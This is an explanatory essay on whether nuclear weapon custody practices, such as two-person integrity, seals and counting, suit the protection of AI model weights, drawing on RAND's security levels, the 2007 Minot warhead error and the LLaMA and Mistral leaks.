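# Why nuclear custody analogies break down for digital model weights

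## Model weights and the proposal to guard them like nuclear weapons

Model weights are the numbers an artificial intelligence model learns during training. They determine what the model can do, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their frontier models (the most capable of their time) secret, partly to protect their investment and partly because a stolen model could help a hostile state or criminal group do serious harm. Several researchers and commentators have therefore proposed guarding weights with practices from fields that secure dangerous things, including nuclear weapons.

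### What a thief would take

A language model is a long chain of multiplications and additions. It converts text into numbers, then uses many large tables of numbers, called weights, to calculate a probability for each word or piece of a word that might come next. The weights start out random, and training software makes small adjustments to them over an enormous quantity of text until the predictions become good. The finished weights are a set of files that contain only numbers.

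The size of those files is the number of parameters (individual weights) multiplied by the bytes each one occupies. A model with one trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up two terabytes. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, uses the same trillion-parameter example and arrives at a few terabytes, depending on the numerical precision. Although that is very large for a file, a pocket-sized drive can hold it.

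A thief who has the weights also needs computing power and the model's architecture, and neither is much of an obstacle. The computing power is for inference, which means running the finished model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, puts the cost of inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. The architecture is the plan of how the tables of weights fit together. An engineer can memorise it, and a thief might infer it from the weights themselves. Training costs far more. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief avoids that cost as well as the developer's monitoring, and can remove the developer's safeguards with further training.

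Weights pass through several places between training and use. During training they are in the memory of accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic, and the training software regularly saves copies to storage. Researchers then load the saved weights to study them or to fine-tune them, which means training them further on a smaller, more specific dataset. The company runs the resulting model for its own staff and serves it to customers, usually through an application programming interface (API), which passes text in and out while the weights stay on the company's machines. Sometimes another organisation runs the model on its own premises. RAND treats these as five separate environments to protect: training, research, internal deployment, public API deployment and on-premises deployment. Thiergart (2025) said in *Security*, a May talk on protecting data centres, that weights were still sometimes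 stored on researchers' laptops, though she expected companies to move them back into data centres.

### RAND's five levels

Most discussion of weight security now uses a scale from the RAND report. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. They sorted attackers by resources and skill, and defined a security level for defending against each class.

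| Level | Attacker | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers making untargeted attacks | Likely to stop them |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate-effort or opportunistic attacks | Likely to stop most attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Likely to stop them |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations | Likely to stop most operations |
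| SL5 | The most capable states in the handful of operations they care about most | Could plausibly be claimed to stop most operations |

For SL5, the highest level, RAND asks only for a plausible claim of security, but in 2024 it wrote that "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible." Its researchers did not believe that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. They expected that a company would need both help from the national security community and hardware that did not yet exist in a usable form.

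The leading companies are still some way below the top of the scale. In early December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3. Brianna Rosen, who once worked on the White House National Security Council and has since examined both firms' security, said they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). That is a fair objection to the rating's precision, but it does less to rebut the overall finding, because Anthropic's own risk report of August 2026 had put sophisticated insiders, and states using novel chains of attack, outside the scope of its current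 safeguards. The company added that no frontier developer meets that bar.

Earlier estimates are similar. A 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, placed most labs at SL2 to SL3 and SL5 perhaps five years of research away. In May 2025, Thiergart guessed that most labs were finishing SL2 and working towards SL3, with a few starting on parts of SL4 and some much further behind. None of these estimates is an audit, and the levels are so broad that a lab could make real improvements without reaching the next one. Still, the estimates have hardly changed while the models have improved enormously.

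Some preparation for the higher levels has begun. Anthropic reported in 2026 that it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security practices, largely to measure how much those practices reduced productivity, and that it planned to run inference systems in isolated environments soon. Outside the companies, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a first draft of requirements for the top level.

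### What the proposals borrow

One of the more concrete proposals followed two leaks, in which outsiders with authorised access apparently released Meta's LLaMA model and a model from the French company Mistral onto the internet. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish asked how a company could let outside auditors examine a model without its weights leaking. API access alone protects the weights, but they consider it too shallow for a good audit because an auditor who sees only outputs cannot examine the model's internal workings. They propose a secure reading room, which they describe as routine in aerospace, nuclear and intelligence work. The auditor can do anything with the model inside the room, but visitors must hand over their phones at the door. Shielding blocks sound and radio signals, guards stand outside, and staff regularly search the room for devices left behind.

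Volkov and colleagues also suggest a milder version, a locked-down laptop with no USB port, printer connection or video output, which only gives access to the company's research system. A person could still read the screen and type, but could not practically copy terabytes that way. They do not know whether working in such a room would cut an auditor's productivity by 20 per cent or by a factor of ten.

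Other writers would apply the same thinking to whole companies. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) says a Manhattan Project for AI would require fortress-like data centres cut off from outside networks, government background checks and continuous monitoring of staff. It also points to the US National Security Agency (NSA), which began to require two authorised people to sign off on sensitive decisions after its contractor Edward Snowden leaked secret files in 2013. RAND also recommends that more than one person approve sensitive dealings with weights at SL3, and that at SL5 all access be supervised and weights be protected as strongly as top-secret intelligence. Brundage imagines a data centre where no weights leave until several parties agree, and nobody gets near the chips without others watching every move.

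That last picture is close to the two-person rule, under which no one may act alone on a protected asset. The rule is central to nuclear surety, the US programme for preventing the accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, or their loss. Much of the rest comes from protecting information. The sealed reading room belongs to intelligence work, and Los Alamos was guarding knowledge years before there was a stockpile of bombs. "Guard it like a nuclear weapon" tends to mix rules for protecting secrets with rules for protecting warheads. The difference matters because rules for secrets have to allow for a thief who makes a copy and leaves the original behind, while rules for warheads don't.

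The case for borrowing from nuclear security is fairly strong. A theft could harm people far outside the company. Faisal reports that in December 2026 the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, and someone who stole a model capable of such discoveries might be able to repeat them. The likely thieves include states, whose resources few companies have ever had to plan for. RAND cites a count of 231 cyber operations by US spy agencies in 2011 alone. RAND's interviewees disagreed about a great deal, but they largely agreed that insiders are just as worrying. Military and intelligence organisations have dealt with both kinds of threat for decades, so it would be odd for AI companies to start from nothing.

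Yet some people who want much stronger security reject parts of the proposal. Thiergart, who co-leads a cross-industry task force on reaching SL5, considers US security clearances too slow for AI companies and notes that many of their technical staff are not US citizens. She thinks strict compartmentalisation, in which each team knows only its own piece of the work, would reduce productivity too much, and she doubts that engineers would move to the desert to live beside a data centre. AI Frontiers raises a similar problem with background checks, citing an estimate that nearly half of top-tier AI researchers are originally from China.

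### Whether weights can be protected at all

Brundage uses the half-joking term "security doomer" for someone who thinks that AI companies cannot protect their systems from sophisticated state attackers, or could do so only by slowing research to a self-defeating degree. He does not hold this view, but he takes its arguments seriously. Attackers need to succeed only once and can choose among many ways in. They also have money. The Stuxnet operation against Iran's nuclear programme reportedly cost around a billion dollars, and it reached a site that Iran had taken great trouble to secure. AI systems depend on constantly changing software and hardware from many suppliers. By his estimate, no company is more than a few months ahead of its nearest rival, so a company could not sustain a security measure that halved the speed of its research or drove its researchers to a nearby competitor.

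Brundage's reply is to defend fewer things. He doubts that companies can protect most of their algorithmic secrets, the ideas that make training work better, because a person can remember one and pass it on in a sentence or two. In a later report on such secrets, RAND agrees that they are harder to protect than weights but does not consider the task hopeless. Weights are easier to defend partly because they are big, so hardware that limits how fast data can leave a building makes them harder to steal. Almost nobody needs to hold them, either. Customers don't, and most research at an AI company consists of asking a model questions or fine-tuning it, which a well-designed interface can allow without handing over the files. Brundage's goal is to make theft cost much more than building an equivalent model, which is short of perfect security.

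Even on that narrower goal, RAND's experts disagreed sharply. Some thought the measures for SL3 would suffice against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some insisted a company must cut authorised access to the low tens of people, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. With so little direct evidence, much of the argument relies on comparisons, and Brundage offers two.

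The first example is nuclear weapons. He observes that nobody has stolen a warhead and destroyed San Francisco, although plenty of people would have liked to. He anticipates the objection that warheads are easy to guard because they sit unused, and answers that deterrence requires them to be ready at any moment, so planners have had to reconcile security with availability. This is true, but it answers only half of the objection, because a warhead that is kept ready is still not in use, whereas strangers, some of them hostile, use a commercial model all day.

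His second comparison, with cryptographic keys, deals with that better. The private keys that vouch for the identity of websites are very valuable to thieves and in constant use, yet their owners routinely keep them safe. But Sella Nevo, lead author of the 2024 RAND report, told AI Frontiers that decades of trial and error have made cryptographers confident that a key can sign 100 million messages without being exposed. Nobody has comparable evidence for AI models, and researchers have already extracted parts of an OpenAI model just by querying its API. Brundage knows of such cases and regards them as a solvable design fault. He may be right, but in 2025 Nevo knew of no reliable defence.

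Distillation also lets a rival imitate a model without obtaining its weights, by collecting the model's answers in bulk and training another model on them. Brundage thought the danger somewhat overstated, since the imitations he had seen fell short of the best originals. The practice has since grown. In September 2026 three US agencies accused six China-based firms of large-scale campaigns to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Guarding weights does little to stop distillation, but it still denies a rival the original model, which matters if the copy is worse.

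In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo argues that companies invest too little in security partly because they would bear only a fraction of the harm from a compromise. A level of security that one firm cannot afford in a race may still be worth the cost to the public, especially if governments fund some of the research and every competitor has to meet the same standard. The "doomer" is therefore more convincing about what companies will do unprompted than about what is possible.

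### Four differences

It is still unclear whether the rules for warheads, in particular, suit weights. Those rules were developed for a physical object, and weights differ from it in four ways that affect custody. First, a thief can copy a model's weights and leave every original file in place, whereas stealing a warhead removes it. Second, a warhead can stay locked for its entire life, but a company that serves a model must keep decrypted copies of the weights on many machines as long as customers are using it. Third, a second person can stand beside the first when a crew moves a weapon, while software loads and runs weights around the clock without anyone handling them. Fourth, a warhead can go untouched for long stretches, but the engineers who improve a model work with it every day, even if, as Brundage and Nevo maintain, few of them need to read the weights directly.

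## The US rules for handling nuclear weapons and what they assume

Much of how the United States guards its nuclear weapons is secret, but the basic rules are public. The Department of Defense sets standards for the weapons in its custody, and each military service writes more detailed instructions for its own crews. The Department of Energy, which is responsible for designing the warheads, has its own standards. The Air Force's instructions are the most useful for a comparison with model weights because they specify details such as who may be in a room and what to do about a broken seal.

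### Four surety standards

At the top of the system are four surety standards. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) calls for measures to:

1. prevent a weapon that has been in an accident, or that a crew has jettisoned, from producing a nuclear explosion;
2. prevent anyone from deliberately arming, launching or releasing a weapon without an order from competent authority;
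3. prevent accidental arming, launch or release, in normal conditions and in credible abnormal ones;
4. prevent unauthorised access or actions, "by physical or digital means", that may result in a weapon's loss or in its unauthorised arming, launch or release.

The Department defines "prevent" as minimising the chance of an event, without absolute assurance. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) includes a similar caveat and sets numerical limits for weapon designs. The chance of a premature nuclear detonation may not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in any credible accident. Engineers can estimate these probabilities by studying the causes of accidental detonation. The probability of theft, whether of a warhead or a model, is much harder to estimate because thieves study the defences and adapt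 to them.

The words about digital access are new. According to the Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, a press release from December 2024, the standards had not changed in substance since 1960. The old fourth standard required only "adequate security". The Department rewrote it because newer weapon systems rely more on digital technology, which gives attackers new ways in. The change takes effect only once the services have revised their own rules, which is a slow process. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety*, a short policy directive from January 2026, implements the new instruction as general policy, but the detailed instruction for crews, amended in 2022, still has the older wording.

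The new fourth standard is meant to protect the weapon, so it is not a ready-made rule for protecting data such as model weights. It covers an attacker who breaks into the software of a launch system and sends it a false signal, but the harms it lists are the loss of a weapon and unauthorised steps towards firing one. Copying a file without causing either harm would fall under other rules, on classified information. The standards on accidents are even less useful to an AI company, because an accident such as dropping a drive cannot set off the model stored on it.

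### The Two-Person Concept

The Air Force's main defence against a lone insider is its Two-Person Concept. For years the rules were in the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), and their stated aim was to make sure that a lone individual "cannot" perform an incorrect act on a weapon. In 2020 they became a chapter of a much longer document, the Department of the Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), and the stated aim is now only to "minimize and detect opportunities" for such an act.

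The two-person rule applies inside no-lone zones, where at least two authorised people must be present during any task. Crews mark these zones clearly at the inner entry points but may not put up signs on the outside, presumably because a sign would tell an intruder where to go. The form of the rule that requires both people to be physically present is called two-person integrity. Software companies more often use dual authorization, in which two people approve an action before a system performs it.

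Two people do not make a team merely by being there. A commander must authorise each member, and a supervisor must verify that each one:

- has certification under the Personnel Reliability Program, which screens people with nuclear duties;
- knows the nuclear surety requirements of the task;
- can promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorised procedure;
- has completed nuclear surety training;
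- has the job of performing that particular task.

The second person is useful because they can detect a wrong act. Someone who does not understand the work could watch a colleague sabotage a weapon without noticing. Pedersen (2017), in *Two-Person Control*, a history written for Sandia National Laboratories, treats the requirement that team members be able to detect wrong acts as an important step in the development of the rule. A 1979 report for the US Navy listed a two-man rule for access to nuclear material without that requirement. Pedersen notes that the later Air Force rules no longer accepted observation alone. Team members must also stop a wrong procedure immediately and report it.

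Each person takes a course in nuclear surety before their first assignment and again every 15 months. The course ends with a closed-book test of at least 20 questions, and anyone who scores below 80 per cent must retrain and pass a different test before doing nuclear work. Pedersen cites International Atomic Energy Agency advice to rotate partners, since people who always work together can become complacent.

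A crew violates the Two-Person Concept as soon as anyone alone in the zone has a chance to damage or interfere with a weapon, even if the person does nothing. The Air Force does not count every unobserved moment as such a chance, though. A member of a larger group may use a lavatory inside the zone alone, as long as it gives no access to the weapon and the others know where the person is. One partner may also be briefly out of sight when constant observation would be unsafe or physically impossible.

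The people who control entry to a no-lone zone must also follow the Two-Person Concept, but they may not form a team with anyone inside. The Air Force does not explain this rule, but it has two likely reasons. A guard at the door cannot tell whether someone across the room has connected the wrong cable, so counting the guard as the second person would leave a worker effectively alone with the weapon. Separating the jobs also means that a thief has to corrupt more people. Similar caution explains why two people with only interim certification may not pair up, and why an unqualified visitor needs a full two-person team as an escort.

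### Who may join a team

Under the Personnel Reliability Program, the Department of Defense requires continuous evaluation of people in nuclear operations, beyond a background check at hiring. Pedersen quotes the criteria of the equivalent programme for chemical weapons: emotional and mental stability, trustworthiness, physical competence and adequate training. A 1987 report on chemical munitions for the US Marines described the chemical programme's requirements as the same as the nuclear ones.

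Continuing evaluation matters because people's circumstances change and even careful screening misses things. In 2007 a security technician with financial problems robbed the vault of a California casino, restraining four employees and leaving with more than $1 million. A representative of the casino's owners said he had cleared many security checks. AI companies could copy continuing evaluation more easily than most other parts of the nuclear system, though no screening would flag an honest engineer whose laptop had been compromised.

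One rule excludes people because of what they know. The Department of Energy uses the label Sigma 14 for sensitive information about how someone could cause a deliberate, unauthorised nuclear detonation, including ways to bypass a weapon's protections. People with access to Sigma 14 information may not join a two-person team that could get access to a weapon. The armed services must keep track of everyone they have briefed on it.

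The rule keeps people who know how to defeat a weapon's safeguards from having the chance to do it. It probably also helps ensure that the second person can catch a wrong act. An expert in bypassing safeguards might do something that looks like routine maintenance to a partner who has only learned the approved procedure, so two people would be present without really checking each other. A related category, Sigma 15, covers the design and function of the controls on a weapon's use. The Pentagon informs the services when their staff receive access to Sigma 14 or Sigma 15, but the ban applies only to Sigma 14.

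An AI company that adopted the same principle would keep people who know its security weaknesses away from the weights. Those people may well be the engineers it needs to repair the systems that hold the weights.

### Seals, codes and certification

The Two-Person Concept applies while people are at work, and the rest of the time the Air Force relies partly on seals. Some are pieces of soft material that a crew crimps around a wire with a special die, leaving a distinctive mark. Others lock permanently when closed and carry a serial number. The wire runs through a switch, cover, handle or lever, so nobody can move the part without breaking or altering the wire or seal. A more advanced kind, the tamper detection indicator, shows whether someone has activated a critical component or reached its interior. The NSA develops these for the Air Force, and some need special equipment to read.

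An intact seal is evidence against tampering only if a thief could not have cut off the original and fitted an identical replacement. The Air Force therefore requires people who do not install the seals to store and account for the unused ones and the dies that mark them. Only two-person teams may fit seals or verify that they are intact.

The precautions are very elaborate at the launch control centres of Minuteman III missiles. During some maintenance, once the crew has removed all critical components, one qualified person may watch one of the doors alone. The door must have two combination locks, and no individual may know both combinations. In one version, the watcher knows one combination and the maintenance team knows the other. The team then adds a numbered wire seal and checks the number with someone at another site, both when fitting the seal and when deliberately breaking it. The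 team receives its seals each day and may not store unused ones on site.

The nuclear system also contains secrets, such as the codes in its control equipment, and the Air Force relies less on seals to protect these. A tamper indicator may not replace the Two-Person Concept for a device if an operational code has passed through it and cannot be overwritten. For some equipment, two-person control continues until new codes have replaced all the old ones inside. A plausible reason is that a broken seal reveals tampering only after it has happened, when a crew can still inspect and repair a machine part but cannot make a stolen code secret again.

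These codes are the closest thing in the nuclear rules to model weights, because a thief needs only a copy. But unlike a stolen code, which becomes useless once the code is replaced, a stolen model still works after the company trains a new one.

Besides using seals and teams, the military must certify procedures, people, equipment, software, facilities and whole organisations before they take part in nuclear operations. The Air Force keeps a master list of certified equipment, and its safety centre can ask for a second evaluation from an organisation with no responsibility for designing, building or maintaining the item. Inspectors later check the units. If a unit receives an unsatisfactory rating, its service has 24 hours after the formal critique to notify the responsible assistant secretary of defence.

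All of this is slow. For example, technical orders with nuclear surety procedures must reach the safety centre at least 120 days before a unit wants certification. The delay is tolerable because the weapon will still be there in four months, in much the same condition.

### One job from entry to resealing

An alteration to a bomb at an Air Force maintenance facility may require the crew to open a sealed cover. The exact steps depend on the weapon and the base, but the public rules are detailed enough to outline the job.

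An office at the command responsible for nuclear bombers and missiles must file a statement of intent at least 180 days before maintenance for a planned product change. The statement describes the job, names the facility and identifies any safety features the crew will temporarily remove, bypass or disable. Engineers check that the building is suitable, and the Air Force Safety Center must approve the procedure before anyone uses it.

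On the day of the job, the crew receives a briefing on the operation, the boundaries of the no-lone zone, the location of the live weapons and critical components, radiation, emergencies and the Two-Person Concept. A separate pair of entry controllers lets in only authorised people. Inside, the crew checks the seal before breaking it. If the seal is already broken or shows signs of tampering, the unit must investigate. It must keep control of the system, check the system's integrity and call in the unit's weapons safety manager before anyone reseals it.

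If the seal is intact, the crew opens the cover and begins. Each partner must know the job well enough to notice the other's mistakes, and both must follow the nuclear surety steps exactly as written. Crews in a building without a working lightning protection system must also halt weapon operations when lightning comes within ten miles.

After the alteration, the two team members close the cover, fit a new seal and immediately verify it. They destroy the old seal's distinctive marking if it was the soft, crimped kind, and someone else accounts for the remains. The two must maintain the Two-Person Concept until another authorised team relieves them or they have secured the weapon.

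The weapon is not used during this work. It leaves the facility unchanged except for the alteration and is again held for possible use.

### When both people fail

Pedersen opens his history with two robberies in which thieves overcame two-person control. In November 1983, six armed men entered a Brink's-Mat warehouse near London's Heathrow Airport. Two guards had the keys to the vault, and each knew only part of its combination. The robbers poured flammable liquid over both and threatened their lives until they gave in, then left with three tons of gold. An employee who pretended to be a victim was an accomplice. He had supplied a key to the front door and information about the alarms, and told the robbers which two guards to threaten.

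In December 2004 a gang targeted two officials of the Northern Bank in Belfast, Chris Ward and his supervisor Kevin McMullan, who both had keys to the vault. The gang knew where the men lived. It held Ward's family and kidnapped McMullan's wife. The next day the two officials went to work as usual, waited for their colleagues to leave and let the robbers in. The gang took £26.5 million. Prosecutors later charged Ward with involvement, but the court acquitted him, so the robbery is a much clearer case of coercion than of collusion.

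Suppose, for illustration, that one guard in a thousand would help a thief. If two guards decide independently, the chance that both would help is one in a million. But if a gang threatens both guards' families at once, their choices are no longer independent, and the second guard adds very little protection. Collusion has the same effect, because a corrupt guard can recruit a partner or tell outsiders whom to threaten.

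To prevent accidental detonations, the Department of Energy requires a second, independent safeguard in case the first fails. It counts safeguards that depend on each other as one. By that reasoning, two guards whom the same gang can coerce are closer to one safeguard than two.

The two-person rule can still stop a disturbed or greedy individual, and nuclear weapons have other layers of protection. Kidnappers who coerced a maintenance crew would still have to get a heavy object out of a guarded base, and some weapons have permissive action links, coded locks that prevent arming without the right code. An engineer at an AI company under the same threat might only have to start a file transfer. States are among the likely thieves of model weights, so AI companies have at least as much reason as a bank to plan for coercion.

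An older robbery in Pedersen's history is even closer to the theft of a model. In 1855 a British railway carried gold coins from London towards Paris in safes with two locks. It kept one key in London and the other in the port of Folkestone, so that nobody could open the safes on the train. Edward Ager, a career criminal with helpers inside the company, obtained wax impressions of both keys and removed the gold before the train reached Folkestone. Officials in France found one firm's box about forty pounds lighter than its recorded weight, but someone counting the keys would have found none missing. Model weights are more like the keys than the gold, because a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place.

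### Six assumptions

The nuclear rules work as well as they do partly because of facts about warheads that their authors could take for granted. Six of them matter for model weights:

1. *The asset is a countable object.* The Department of Defense defines custody as responsibility for the control and movement of weapons and for access to them. If a thief takes one, there is one fewer. People can still lose track, as they did with six warheads in 2007, but a correct count reveals the loss.
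2. *It is in one place.* The military defines access as close proximity, and it can draw a no-lone zone around a weapon. In one approved storage method for critical components, alarms must cover every opening larger than 96 square inches, presumably because a person could not get through anything smaller.
3. *Tampering leaves marks.* Seals depend on this. A thief who opens a sealed cover has to break something, while reading a file does not change it. A computer can record that someone read the file, but an intruder who controls the computer may be able to alter the record.
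4. *People do the handling.* A two-person team consists of people with training, designated tasks and certified reliability, who can recognise a wrong act and step in.
5. *Handling is rare.* Six months' notice for an alteration is bearable if alterations are infrequent. It would be absurd for a team that changes its software several times a day.
6. *The asset is guarded far more often than it is used.* A weapon spends nearly all its life in storage, in transport, under maintenance or on alert, and only the president can order its use. Its guards can refuse almost everyone almost all the time.

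The two-person rule has worked less well in biological laboratories, where some of these assumptions fail even though the asset is physical. A thief can take a small sample of a pathogen and grow more, and researchers work with pathogens routinely. Pedersen describes how a researcher took 22 vials of Ebola material from a Canadian high-security laboratory in January 2009. Senior officials did not learn the vials were missing until nearly four months later, when US customs officers found them in the trunk of his car. He said he wanted to continue his research at his new job.

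In the same year, a US Defense Science Board task force studied the two-person rule for military biology laboratories. It thought the rule could help against insiders but called it burdensome, costly and physically dangerous for the second person, and warned that treating everyone as a suspect would lower morale. It said video monitoring could be better at detecting and deterring theft. A national biosecurity advisory board likewise declined to recommend a federal mandate and left the decision to individual laboratories, even after the FBI had identified an Army researcher as its suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people.

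## Six misplaced warheads in 2007 and a leaked language model in 2023

Nuclear custody rules rely on a correct count to reveal a missing weapon. This approach was severely tested in August 2007, when the US Air Force unknowingly flew six nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana. Nearly every check before take-off failed, yet the Air Force got all six back. In March 2023, someone posted Meta's language model LLaMA on the internet, and Meta had no way to retrieve it.

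The useful comparison is between what the Air Force and Meta could each do once they knew that custody had failed. The two cases do not show which organisation was more careful, because the Air Force made a mistake in which no thief was involved, while Meta had deliberately given copies of its model to outsiders.

### From Minot to Barksdale

In 2007 the Air Force was moving cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. Crews at Minot removed the warheads, and B-52 bombers then flew the inert missiles south, with a rack of six, called a pylon, under each wing. Flying them would take eight months instead of the 24 needed to move them overland, and would save $1.6 million. A missile with a warhead looks the same from the outside as one without, so the crews depended on labels, records and inspections to tell them apart.

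The trouble began when someone in the maintenance section replaced one of the two pylons planned for the 30 August flight, as the investigating officer, Raaberg, found in *Commander Directed Report of Investigation Concerning an Unauthorized Transfer of Nuclear Warheads*. According to *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, the change was made because the substitute's missiles had parts closer to their expiry dates. Crews prepared the substitute for the flight. But supervisors ran their meetings from slides produced by a very junior airman, and the slides still listed the original pylon, whose missiles still had their warheads. The squadron also issued a signed weekly schedule, but according to Raaberg nobody followed it, including the commander.

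At 8:49 a.m. on 29 August, a handling team opened the shelter that held the loaded pylon. The team should first have examined every missile inside by shining a flashlight through a small diamond-shaped window and reading the label on the payload. The Defense Science Board estimates that this takes about 45 minutes, but the team towed the pylon out after 22. One driver later testified that he had seen nobody checking the pylon or even carrying a flashlight.

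Staff also failed to act on other warnings. The inert pylon had a paper sign on each side marking it for the ferry flight, but nobody asked why the loaded pylon had none. A maintenance supervisor told the handling section that her workshop had never prepared the loaded pylon. The man she spoke to telephoned the team, accepted its assurance that the pylon was on the schedule, and did not call her back. A controller then approved the move without opening the tracking software, which correctly listed the warheads. He testified that nobody had trained him to check it. The next morning the B-52's navigator should have inspected all 12 missiles, but looked at only one, on the inert pylon.

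Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call* recounts that the procedures required four different groups to check the payloads. All four groups thought they were handling inert missiles, and each could assume that another had looked. Because they shared this false belief, four checks gave little more protection than one. The Board found that crews had been saving time by hitching up the trailer during the first inspection, and that some did not think the word "verify" on their checklists required a physical check. The Air Force had also stopped making crews check serial numbers and sign for a bomber's weapons at each handover, although it still did so for the warheads of intercontinental missiles. The two-person rule made no difference, because nobody on the team that entered the shelter was looking for a warhead.

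The bomber sat at Minot overnight without the extra guards that nuclear weapons require. It then flew more than 1,400 miles to Barksdale, where it spent nine hours on the ramp. A convoy crew came to take the missiles into storage, checked the payloads as the procedure required, and found the warheads. Nobody had noticed they were missing for over 36 hours, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008), the record of a hearing the following February.

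At that hearing, Lieutenant General Daniel Darnell said that the weapons had always been in the hands of American airmen. When Senator Carl Levin asked whether the pilots knew they had nuclear weapons on board, Darnell said they did not, and explained that he meant only that the weapons had never left the aircraft. Levin was right that this is poor custody. But it was enough to get the warheads back, because they had stayed together in one place and the first people to look properly could see what they were.

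The Air Force then counted every nuclear weapon in its custody and found them all. Raaberg, who interviewed more than 70 witnesses, reported that the military's Strategic Command had confirmed the missiles' codes were safe, and that nobody had accessed the missiles electronically. The Air Force temporarily withdrew the nuclear certification of 90 people and removed seven leaders from their positions. It could reconstruct almost hour by hour where the warheads had been, and be confident that nobody else had one.

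### How LLaMA and a Mistral model spread

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes of up to 65 billion parameters. The weights of the largest version take up about 130 gigabytes at two bytes each. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) offered the model under a noncommercial licence to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry, with access approved case by case. Successful applicants could download the files, so each approval could put another lawful copy on a computer that Meta did not control.

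CyberScoop reported that a link to the model appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board, on a Friday in early March, and that several torrents soon spread it across the internet. People who download a file by torrent also pass pieces of it to each other, so no central server holds the only public copy. Someone used Meta's page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to ask the company to add a torrent link.

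Meta did not deny the leak. It told Vice that some people had tried to get around the approval process, and it defended its policy of sharing models with researchers (*Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*). It also appeared to be sending takedown requests, and at least one GitHub repository went offline. Takedown requests can make a file harder to find on well-known websites, but they don't remove copies that people have already downloaded, and 4chan members were already claiming to run LLaMA on their own machines. Even if they had promised to delete their copies, Meta could not have checked that they did.

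In June two senators wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on behalf of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023). They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and what it had done to track the model's distribution and use. They also asked whether Meta had considered offering access through an API or a sandbox, a restricted environment that Meta controlled. The senators put "leak" in quotation marks because they thought Meta should have expected the model to spread. They acknowledged that open models help researchers find flaws, but warned that a model like LLaMA, once public, "will always be available to bad actors".

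Meta could reasonably have predicted the leak. Suppose it had approved 1,000 people and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the files. If they acted independently, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63 per cent. More careful vetting would reduce the risk, but a single leak would still be enough to make the model public.

Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024. A user called "Miqu Dev" posted an unfamiliar model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. Users noticed that it took prompts in the same format as Mistral's models and performed remarkably well. VentureBeat reported that Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old model. The copy was quantised, or stored with less precise numbers so that it could run on weaker computers.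 It also contained a watermark, a hidden mark that can help trace a copy to its source.

Mensch left a comment suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution" and did not ask Hugging Face to remove the files. According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, the company seemed to have no plans to have the model removed. Mensch could joke about the leak because the model was old and Mistral had better ones on the way. Time is about the only thing that reduces the commercial damage from leaked weights. It reduces the risk of misuse less, because an old model can still write the same fraudulent messages it could on the day it leaked.

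Both leaks followed deliberate sharing, so we can learn little from them about how hard it is to break into a company and steal its best model. A more recent incident involved a model much closer to the frontier. Fortune (2026) reported in April a leak of Anthropic's Mythos, which the company had restricted to about 40 organisations. David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, was not surprised, since thousands of people in those organisations probably had access. But unauthorised access to a model is not evidence that anyone copied its weights. If outsiders only use a model on its developer's machines, the developer can cut them off, which Meta could not do once LLaMA's weights had leaked.

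### What a count can show

Suppose a storage site holds six warheads and a server holds a one-terabyte file of model weights. A thief removes one warhead and copies the file.

| | Before the theft | After the theft |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads in the store | 6 | 5 |
| Warheads held by the thief | 0 | 1 |
| Weight files on the server | 1 | 1 |
| Size of the file on the server | 1 terabyte | 1 terabyte |
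| Checksum of the file on the server | A | A |
| Weight files held by the thief | 0 | 1 |

The owner can inspect the store and the server but not the thief's possessions. The store has an obvious gap, but everything on the server is in order, including the checksum, a short code that a computer calculates from the entire contents of a file. Changing even one weight would almost certainly change the checksum, so the check is good at detecting sabotage. But copying a file only reads it, so the checksum stays the same.

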